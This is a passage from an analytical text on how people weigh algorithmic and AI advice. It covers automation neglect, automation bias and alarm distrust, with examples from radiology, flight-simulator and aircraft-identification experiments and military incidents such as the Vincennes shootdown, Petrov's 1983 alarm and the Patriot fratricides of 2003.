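The participants' standards may favour the radiologists, who could share mistakes that the algorithm doesn't make. The claim that the algorithm is better than most radiologists depends on the choice of standard, but the lack of an average benefit from its predictions holds under all of them, because the predictions don't reduce the error in any row. The history helps only if the people who set the standard used it too. This is expected, since using the history can't bring a radiologist closer to a standard set without it.

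The fitted weights depend on whether the radiologists' stated probabilities are well calibrated. When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the unaided estimates before fitting, the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best, but the weight on the algorithm (b = 0.60) was now almost as large as the weight on the radiologists' own estimate (d = 0.64).

With these weights, a radiologist whose unaided reading implies a 30% probability would state 68% in the earlier case, which is too high instead of too low. The evidence is therefore better for the error of ignoring the overlap than for automation neglect, whose size is much less certain.

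The algorithm's predictions also seem to have been too high. They averaged about 31% in the first group of radiologists, although the panel found the two conditions in only about 15% of cases. A radiologist who took a displayed 40% at face value may have settled on too high an estimate for that reason as well.

### Recommendations without probabilities

Many systems do not show a probability. Kovach and colleagues studied this case with 377 US residents, who each looked at photographs of 160 faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. After each estimate, they received the message "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" from an "AI Assistant" and could change their estimate. The study produced 60,252 usable pairs of estimates.

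The algorithm was right 76% of the time. The participants were right 62% of the time before the recommendation and 66% afterwards, where an estimate counts as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. Unlike the radiologists, they gained from the algorithm on average, but they would have gained much more by following it every time. Its recommendations were more accurate than the first estimates of 98% of the participants.

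In 79% of cases people left their estimate unchanged, and 32 participants never changed one. When people did respond, the size of the change depended on how strongly the recommendation contradicted them:

- If it confirmed an estimate below 10% or above 90%, the average change was less than one percentage point.
- If it contradicted an estimate between 40% and 60%, the average change was about 8 points.
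- If it contradicted an estimate below 10% or above 90%, the average change was 20 to 29 points.

Grether's model cannot produce this pattern. It works in log-odds, so a given signal changes a probability near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%.

The participants did the opposite. The algorithm gave the "over 21" recommendation for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. The table compares what different rules predict after this recommendation with what people did:

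| First estimate | Bayes' rule | Grether's model, fitted | Threshold rule, fitted | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 10% | 29% | 32% |
| About 45% | 69% | 62% | 54% | About 53% |

The first two rules treat the recommendation as independent of what the participant saw in the photograph. The fitted Grether model has weights of 0.51 on the recommendation and 0.78 on the prior, plus a small general bias towards "over 21". By these weights, the participants also showed automation neglect.

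A person who follows the threshold rule takes "more likely over 21" to mean a probability of at least 68%. If their own estimate is already higher, they leave it alone. If it is lower, they move it 41% of the way to 68%, so lower estimates move further.

Kovach and colleagues calculate that the threshold rule captures 95% of the predictable variation in people's average updates, compared with 42% for their version of Grether's model, which has the same number of adjustable parameters. A simpler rule with a 50% threshold for everyone captures 91% with one parameter. But in a direct comparison, Grether's model predicted new answers better than the threshold rule for 38% of participants, and the threshold rule was better for the other 62%.

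Large moves away from extreme estimates may be more sensible than they look. Estimates between 96% and 100% were the most common, yet participants were right only 62% of the time, so many of their extreme estimates were probably overconfident. If 20% of the people they gave a 2.5% chance of being over 21 were actually over 21, the correct estimate after an "over 21" recommendation would be 41%, a larger move than they made. A surprising recommendation may also make participants realise they had been too sure.

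Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how the algorithm worked and how often it was right, including its accuracy for people over and under 21. This hardly affected how they updated. At the end, these participants estimated the algorithm's overall accuracy at 68% on average and the others at 67%, a difference that chance could explain. Participants gave the algorithm more weight if they thought it more accurate, and less if they were more confident in their own judgement. Showing an accuracy figure on a console may therefore do little if it does not change how accurate the operator believes the algorithm is.

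### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older experiments on whether people trust algorithms seem to contradict each other. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to human forecasts, which were sometimes their own. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

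Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation" in 2019. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told the same advice came from people. The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Professional forecasters followed the algorithm less than lay people did, which made the forecasters' answers less accurate.

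The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Dietvorst and his colleagues asked people who had just watched an algorithm make mistakes to choose between it and another source. In the experiments by Logg and her colleagues, people could partly follow the advice, and usually had not seen how accurate it was.

Neither result shows whether people give an algorithm the weight that Bayes' rule requires. Someone can show both algorithm appreciation and automation neglect by giving an algorithm's evidence a weight of 0.4 and another person's a weight of 0.2 when both should have a weight of 1. Preferring a person's estimate to an algorithm's is also not an error if that person has information the algorithm lacks.

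### Learning how accurate an algorithm is

The right weight to give an algorithm's estimate depends on the algorithm's accuracy, which users often have to learn from experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used what appeared to be one AI system for three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers had written its answers in advance so they could fix its accuracy in each task.

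Each task had ten rounds. Participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and stated how likely it was to be right in future. The researchers compared these statements with a Bayesian benchmark that treats a person's initial opinion as if it came from a number of imagined earlier trials. If the initial opinion is p and it counts as S trials, then after c right answers and f wrong ones the estimate should be

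(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose a user starts out thinking an algorithm is right 70% of the time, and this opinion counts as 10 trials. One wrong answer should lower the estimate to 7/11, or 64%, and one right answer should instead raise it to 8/11, or 73%.

Biswas and colleagues found that people moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. The user in the example would go from 70% to about 67% after the wrong answer. But 67% is also correct if the initial opinion counts as 20 trials (S = 20) instead of 10, so slow updating is an error only if the benchmark uses the right S. In most cases, the researchers estimated S from what participants had said they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, so the benchmark reflects those participants' own stated plans. For many of the others, the researchers assumed S = 10.

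People also carried their opinion of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Some carry-over is reasonable when the same system does both tasks and its accuracy in the new one is unknown. But an operator who has seen a console track aircraft reliably may expect too much of it when it starts to identify them.

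Whether participants used the AI's answer depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was. Confidence in their own ability made them somewhat less likely to use it.

The same researchers reanalysed the 7,200 rounds in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) and found that 67% of the changes in stated belief were exactly zero. The slope of actual changes against the benchmark was 0.49 over the rounds they could compare, but 0.95 over the rounds in which people changed their answer. People seemed to update at half speed on average because they often left the slider where it was and otherwise moved it about as far as the benchmark required.

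Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they pay attention. Analyzing only the rounds in which people changed their answer leaves out those in which they updated too little. People may also have kept their answer because their change of mind seemed too small to report. They were more likely to change their answer the more the feedback differed from what they had expected.

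The averages in the other experiments could also hide differences between people. In the face experiment, the average after a strong contradiction was 32%, but some people may have moved past 50% while others did not move at all. In that case, a designer who expected each operator to move to 32% would be wrong about nearly everyone.

### Why the experiments disagree

The algorithm could help the people judging faces more than it could help the radiologists. The radiologists had years of training, and by one standard the algorithm beat fewer than half of them. The people judging faces had no special skill, and nearly all of them were less accurate than the algorithm. Someone who is right 62% of the time will usually benefit from moving towards a source that is right 76% of the time, even if they move by the wrong amount. An expert who is about as accurate as the algorithm has less to gain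 and can lose more by moving at the wrong times.

The form of the advice probably explains part of the difference in how people updated. The radiologists saw a probability, so they could tell when the algorithm was unsure. People who see only a recommendation cannot tell this, and if they already agree with it, they have no obvious reason to change their estimate. However, they also cannot misread the probability, as the radiologists did. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give the same people both kinds of advice about the same cases.

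The experiments also asked for the second estimate in different ways. The participants judging faces stated a probability and could change it seconds later, after a reminder that they did not have to, which made it easy to keep the first answer. Many of the radiologists gave their two estimates at least two weeks apart and had to form a new one each time. The share of unchanged answers in the face experiment may therefore reflect the procedure as much as trust in algorithms.

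Feedback may explain why Dietvorst and his colleagues found a strong reaction to mistakes while Biswas and colleagues found slow updating. The first group also measured a choice, while the second measured a stated belief, and a small drop in belief can reverse a choice between two sources of similar accuracy. The half-speed figure combines right and wrong answers, so it could hide a stronger reaction to the wrong ones. Air-defence operators often never learn what an aircraft was, so they get much less feedback than the participants in either experiment, and their first impression of an algorithm may last much longer.

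## Automation bias and distrust of alarms

People in the updating experiments had time to consider both the case and an algorithm's estimate. An air-surveillance operator often has several jobs at once, and may look at a contact only because the console has raised an alarm. In these conditions, people often follow an automated aid when it is wrong, even if they could have checked it. Researchers who study pilots and control-room staff call this automation bias.

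Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, such as firing at an airliner because the console labels it "hostile". An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it, such as overlooking an aircraft approaching a defended area when the console gives no alert.

### The flight-simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a matching experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight short flights.

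Half the students had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could always find the right answer by checking the instruments.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the six events that the aid missed | 59% | 97% |
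| Followed the six wrong directives | 65% | – |
| Responded correctly to the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Responded correctly to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Only one student followed none of the wrong directives, and nine followed all six.

In the NASA report's figures for the 1999 experiment, people with the aid did better over all 100 events, because the aid was usually right. People without it did better only on the 12 events where the aid failed. Skitka and colleagues leave out this limit when they summarise the experiment by saying that people without the aid outperformed those with it.

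The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 points when it failed. If those figures stayed the same at other failure rates, the aid would lower accuracy overall once it failed on more than about one event in five. The real limit could be higher, since people would probably check such an unreliable aid more often.

### Attention, trust and responsibility

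*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias together with those on complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. The research suggests three explanations: people may move their attention to other tasks, trust an aid because it has worked well before, or feel that the aid has taken over part of their responsibility.

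There is good evidence that attention affects complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people caught nearly all the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but missed many more when they also had manual tasks.

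However, the flight-simulator students who had the aid seem to have watched the gauges less without putting noticeably more effort into anything else. They tracked the target no better than the students without the aid and found the work equally difficult.

People also check an aid less when it has a good record. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research in 2016 and found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate aid fails less often, but its past success can make each failure more dangerous.

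Among the students with the aid, those who thought it was wrong more often tended to follow fewer of its wrong directives, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, but the table of correlations supports this reading.) On average, the students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time, so simple overconfidence in its accuracy cannot explain why they followed most of its wrong directives.

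The evidence on responsibility comes from a questionnaire. Students who said the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. But saying that the aid made them more accurate correlated almost as strongly with errors, so the data do not separate off-loading responsibility from trusting the aid. The students also answered after the flights, so some may have noticed that they had been following the aid and described their attitude to fit.

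Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals, although a second person should have helped if the only problem were that one person cannot watch everything. Each student in a pair may have left the checking to the other, but the co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so divided attention could explain the result too.

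The same experiment gives some evidence that the two errors have different causes. Students warned about both errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.8 among students given the usual instructions. The warning had no effect on omission errors. This makes sense because a directive gives people a cue to check, whereas avoiding omission errors requires them to check all the time.

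In experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, some participants accepted an automated aid's wrong diagnosis even after opening the displays that contradicted it. They may not have taken in what they saw, or they may have noticed the conflict and believed the aid anyway. Researchers cannot tell which happened from a record of the displays each person opened.

### Radiologists and physicians with deliberately wrong advice

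Experts might be expected to resist an aid that contradicts what they can see. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

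| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the system's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their ratings, and were especially likely to follow the system when it wrongly suggested a more suspicious category.

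Every radiologist saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done alone. Some would have misread some of these mammograms without help. The drop from about 80% to 20% is the difference between good advice and bad advice, and the harm from bad advice compared with no advice is probably smaller.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan has the same limitation. They gave 44 physicians six written cases with a language model's advice. All the physicians had completed a course on using AI. For half of them, chosen at random, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the physicians whose advice was always correct.

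The difference in the three flawed cases was probably about twice the 12-point average, because both groups had good advice on the other three. Part of that difference may be because the first group lacked good advice in those cases, rather than because the errors misled them. The trial would have needed a third group working without the model to separate the two effects. It does show that these physicians could still be misled by bad advice after taking a course on AI.

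### Identifying aircraft with a wrong recommendation

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task similar to the air-surveillance operator's. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some partly hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

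They did so 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to follow its advice most readily, and the results fit. After advice from the algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have given 50%. People who are nearly guessing have little reason to prefer their own first answer, so switching often is not necessarily a mistake. The advice was not much use either, because the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right. If right and wrong recommendations were equally likely,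 the advice was right only half the time. The participants could not easily have known this.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier aircraft, which participants could identify from the picture alone. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, members of the public switched to the wrong answer in 18.2% of trials and cadets in 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

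These percentages understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include trials in which the person had already made the same mistake and had nothing to switch. During practice, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If they were as accurate in the main task, wrong advice led the public to abandon roughly a third of their correct answers and the cadets roughly a tenth of theirs.

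Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, all attended one selective American academy, and took the survey three years after the public did. They did seem better at judging when to trust the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested as when it was "still undergoing testing". The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

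The experiment covers only commission errors, since every aircraft appeared on the screen and participants had to classify each one. They also did only one task at a time. Cadets who had to watch the whole sky while answering the radio might do worse.

### When people stop responding to alarms

Frequent false alarms can produce the opposite failure, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If the console sounds an alarm for every aircraft that fails to answer the query, 98 of every 117 alarms are false. An operator who has checked dozens of false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it.

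In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues varied the share of alarms that were true and found that most participants responded to about that share of the alarms. Matching the rate in this way is usually a poor policy, because if an alarm with a 16% chance of being true is worth checking, so is every other alarm like it.

Suppose, as before, that a fighter can always identify the aircraft in time, and that sending one costs a tenth as much as missing a hostile aircraft. Counting each miss as 1, the costs of responding to the 117 alarms are:

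| Policy | Alarms checked | Hostile aircraft missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every alarm | 117 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Check 16% of alarms at random | 19 | 16 | 17.8 |
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 19 | 19.0 |

Matching is almost as bad as ignoring the alarm completely. However, a slower response can be sensible if the operator uses the time to look at other evidence. An operator who first checks whether the aircraft has a flight plan may make better decisions than one who reacts at once.

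An operator can also trust an alarm's silence without trusting the alarm. Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, calls responding when an alarm sounds "compliance" and refraining from action when it is silent "reliance". Neither is good or bad in itself. How much of each is justified depends on how the engineer has set the alarm. For the emissions receiver, with 1 contact in 50 hostile and the three settings from the section on choosing when to act:

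| Setting | Probability of hostile after an alarm | Probability of hostile after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7% | 0.5% |
| Original | 17% | 1.1% |
| Strict | 40% | 1.6% |

A lenient setting gives the operator less reason to comply with an alarm and more reason to rely on the alarm's silence. If people drew only the conclusions that each kind of error supports, false alarms would reduce their compliance and misses would reduce their reliance.

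In practice, false alarms seem to reduce both people's compliance with an alarm when it sounds and their reliance on its silence. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students who monitored a system while doing a tracking task. An aid that often missed faults appeared to reduce only reliance. An aid that often gave false alarms reduced both, and it hurt overall performance more. One likely reason is that people notice a false alarm whenever they check it, but may never learn of a fault that both they and the aid missed.

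When a designer makes an alarm more sensitive so that it misses less, operators may start to ignore the alarms and also spend time checking for things that the system would almost certainly have caught.

The cry-wolf effect does not always occur outside the laboratory. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Of these alerts, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded.

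Controllers can see on their displays whether two aircraft are converging, so they can judge well whether an alert is true. An operator who is told that an aircraft has not answered a coded query cannot see whether it is friendly, and so has less evidence for deciding which alarms to take seriously.

### How automation bias and automation neglect can both be true

These results can be consistent with the finding that radiologists gave an algorithm's predictions too little weight, because the two lines of research use different measures. Some economists compare people's updates with Bayes' rule across all cases, and call it automation bias only if people give an algorithm too much weight on average. Human-factors researchers count how often people follow an aid when it is wrong.

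The same person can show neglect on the first measure and bias on the second. Suppose an aid labels 90% of hostile aircraft and 10% of other aircraft as "hostile", so the label has a likelihood ratio of 9. An operator gives the label half the weight it deserves in log-odds, so they multiply the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 3 (the square root of 9) instead of 9. False alarms and misses are equally bad, so the operator should act when the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 50%.

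The operator sees 1,000 contacts that their own evidence puts at 40% and another 1,000 that it puts at 20%. Those estimates are calibrated and the aid's errors are independent of them. This is what happens when the aid labels a contact "hostile":

| Own estimate | Correct probability | Operator's probability | Operator's decision | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 67% | Act | 360 | 60 |
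| 20% | 69% | 43% | Don't act | 180 | 80 |

The operator follows 60 of the 140 wrong labels (43%) and ignores 180 of the 540 right ones (33%). A human-factors researcher who tested only the wrong labels would find substantial automation bias, but an economist who fitted the weights would correctly report automation neglect.

In this example, an operator who followed Bayes' rule would act on every "hostile" label, including all 140 wrong ones. That operator would make more commission errors than the operator who gives the label half its proper weight, but fewer total errors after a "hostile" label (140 compared with 240). The number of wrong prompts someone follows is therefore not enough to establish that they trust an aid too much, because that also depends on what else they could have known.

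The flight-simulator experiment meets this condition. The gauges were always right, so no amount of trust in the aid could justify a response that contradicted them. The easier aircraft pictures nearly meet it, because participants could check the advice against the picture, though only for a few seconds. A mammogram is more ambiguous, and an inexperienced radiologist may have good reason to defer to a system that seems accurate. Some of the errors in the mammogram experiment may therefore have been reasonable decisions based on advice that the researchers had falsified.

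One person can also show both patterns because their attention is uneven. An operator might ignore the aid on nine contacts out of ten, because they have time to study the radar themselves, and copy its answer on the tenth because they are busy. On average they give the aid very little weight, but they still repeat its errors on the contacts they have no time to study.

Averages can hide this kind of behaviour. People judging faces, for instance, usually ignored the recommendation but sometimes moved their judgement a long way towards it. The flight-simulator students rated their aid as less reliable than it was, yet followed most of its wrong directives. Asking people how far they trust an aid, or measuring their average response to it, may not reveal what they will do when short of time.

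Experiments on weights also cannot detect most omission errors. The radiologists were given each X-ray and had to state a probability for each condition, so they could not overlook a case because the algorithm did not flag it. An operator, however, must first decide which of many contacts to look at. If the console never draws attention to a hostile aircraft, the operator may never form an estimate to combine with the algorithm's.

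## Military cases of ambiguous sensor data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's computers had recorded the radar track and many of the operators' actions, so investigators could compare the sensor data with what the crew told their captain, which is possible for few other military accidents.

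### The Vincennes and Flight 655

The following account comes mainly from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment across the operations room. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

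| | Ship's recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, which Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude just before firing | Above 12,000 ft and climbing | About 7,800 ft and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Path | Inside its airway, 3 to 4 miles off centre | Moving into an attack position |

The true speed was almost useless as evidence, because an Airbus usually climbs at 350–370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350–400. The code was potentially much stronger evidence. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send it.

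The ship's main system queried the airliner automatically and never received a Mode II reply. The Mode II reading came from a separate display, which shows replies only from an area that the operator selects. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft as it took off and didn't change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the selected area stayed near the airport while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered the query, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its reply to the ship. The supervisor then attributed that reply to the airliner.

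He announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit, and another operator added the label "F-14" to the large display. Several people also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14, but the operator there denied this. So one brief reading may have seemed to come from several sources.

The crew could infer little from the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings. A briefing for arriving ships had said that airliners would not answer on the military distress frequency. The pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to listen to the civil one, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

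The mistaken reports of a descent are harder to explain. Anyone at a console could call up the altitude, and the operators who read it into the radio warnings gave it correctly. But in the last half-minute or so before the decision to fire, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's air-defence adviser, who said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them," passed this on without looking at his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

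Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator, convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations, such as the coordinator confusing range with altitude. The report does not list the internal circuit among those recorded, so the evidence for what the coordinator said comes from testimony. Memory had certainly altered some of that testimony. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, which was the position of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

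### How much the two errors mattered

In the month before, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. These proportions are a poor base rate for air traffic, because ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look military. About 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in one week.

Departures from Bandar Abbas at that hour are a better population for estimating the probability that the aircraft was an F-14. Flight 655 was scheduled that morning, and F-14s had started a patrol at about the same hour on three of the previous eight days. That suggests rough odds of 3 to 8, or a 27% probability, of an F-14. The sea battle may have raised that probability, since Iranian fighters had flown during a similar battle in April.

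The following likelihoods are assumptions for illustration, not figures from the inquiry:

| Evidence | If an F-14 | If an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to the warnings | 95% | 80% |
| F-14 code | 40% | 1% |
| Steady climb along the airway | 20% | 98% |
| Descent towards the ship | 30% | 2% |

Starting from 27%, and treating the signals as conditionally independent, the probability of an F-14 is then:

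| | Climbing, as recorded | Descending, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| No F-14 code, as recorded | 5% | 80% |
| F-14 code, as reported | 78% | 99.6% |

Either error alone would have made an F-14 the likelier explanation. But the 99.6% figure depends on treating the code and the descent as separate evidence. If the coordinator reported a descent because he had already heard "F-14", he would have done so whatever the aircraft was. His report then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability falls to 95%.

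Even an F-14 would not necessarily have been attacking. F-14s had patrolled from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, and Iran had rarely used fighters against ships since August 1986. Rogers had reasons to be more worried than usual, including the gun battle and intelligence warnings about the holiday weekend, but the crew discussed the aircraft's identity without fully examining its intentions.

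The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about the effect of the errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft closing on his ship the same way. General George Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

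Crowe's argument concerns the decision threshold. Firing at a 5% probability makes sense only if failing to fire at a real threat is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That is hard to defend when a false alarm would destroy a full airliner. The 5% is also the probability that the aircraft was an F-14, not that it was attacking.

The frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was no threat. Two of his crew thought it was a commercial flight. But the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, so he had less to fear from being wrong.

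Fogarty's team concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that nobody in the Navy was culpable. It recommended an option to show altitude on the large display, a way to make the selected area follow the aircraft, and training in crowded civilian airspace. These changes fit the evidence well, since the sensors worked and people made the errors when assigning and reading the data.

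### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the country's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had registered as the flames of rocket engines.

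In interviews from the 1990s onwards, Petrov gave several reasons for his judgement:

- An American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles.
- The satellite system was new, and he did not trust it.
- Operators who checked for visual confirmation did not see any missiles.
- Ground radars did not confirm the attack, although they could not have detected it until some minutes after launch.

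All the numbers in this calculation are assumptions. The base rate of one attack in 10,000 nights amounts to a risk of about 3.6% a year:

| Evidence | If an attack | If no attack | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | | 0.01% |
| Satellite alarm | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 9% |
| Only five missiles | 2% | 80% | 0.025 | 0.25% |
| No visual confirmation | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.13% |
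| No radar confirmation, once possible | 5% | 99% | 0.05 | 0.007% |

The result depends heavily on the system's false-alarm rate. If the system gave a false alarm only once in 100,000 nights instead of once in 1,000, the alarm would have raised the probability of an attack to 91%, and the small number of missiles would have lowered it only to 20%. Nobody could have measured such a low rate on a new system, so Petrov had to base his distrust on what he knew of its development.

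Petrov later described his decision as a 50-50 guess at best, which is far above the figures in the table. Someone who thought an attack was 50% likely could still justify calling the alarm false, but only if they considered a mistaken report of an attack worse than a missed attack. His account does not separate his estimate of the probability from his fear of the consequences.

General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, also described the false alarm in the 1990s, so the evidence for it does not come from Petrov alone. But the evidence for Petrov's reasoning comes almost entirely from interviews he gave years later, when he knew the alarm had been false. He said he had not kept his log during the alarm because his hands were full, and Moscow has not published an inquiry. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations denied that data from a single system could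 have led to a nuclear launch. The claim that Petrov alone prevented a war is therefore much less certain than the claim that he correctly identified a false alarm.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that the Patriot system classified one jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In another incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was Iraqi.

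The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* describes the best-documented case, the loss of a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the aircraft was descending rapidly from 23,000 feet, about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the Patriot battery that shot it down. The Patriot computer classifies objects by how they fly, and this descent met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. When Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, presented the findings to Parliament, he listed the breadth of those criteria and the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment among the causes (Caplin, 2004).

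The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The computer's classification therefore also determined whether the crew could fire. When it misclassified a friendly aircraft as one of these missiles, the crew had about a minute to respond.

An identification query could have corrected the mistake. The Tornado should have answered an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, but FlightGlobal (2004) reports that its identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted query. It was operating without its normal links to battalion headquarters, which may have made the codes harder to obtain.

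The British board of inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. The codes could have helped only if part of the Tornado's equipment still worked, because a transponder without power cannot reply to either query.

The Defense Science Board compares nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights, and gives the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1. Two friendly jets were engaged by mistake, or about 1 in 20,000 flights. But because enemy missiles were so rare, those two jets accounted for 18% of the 11 engagements.

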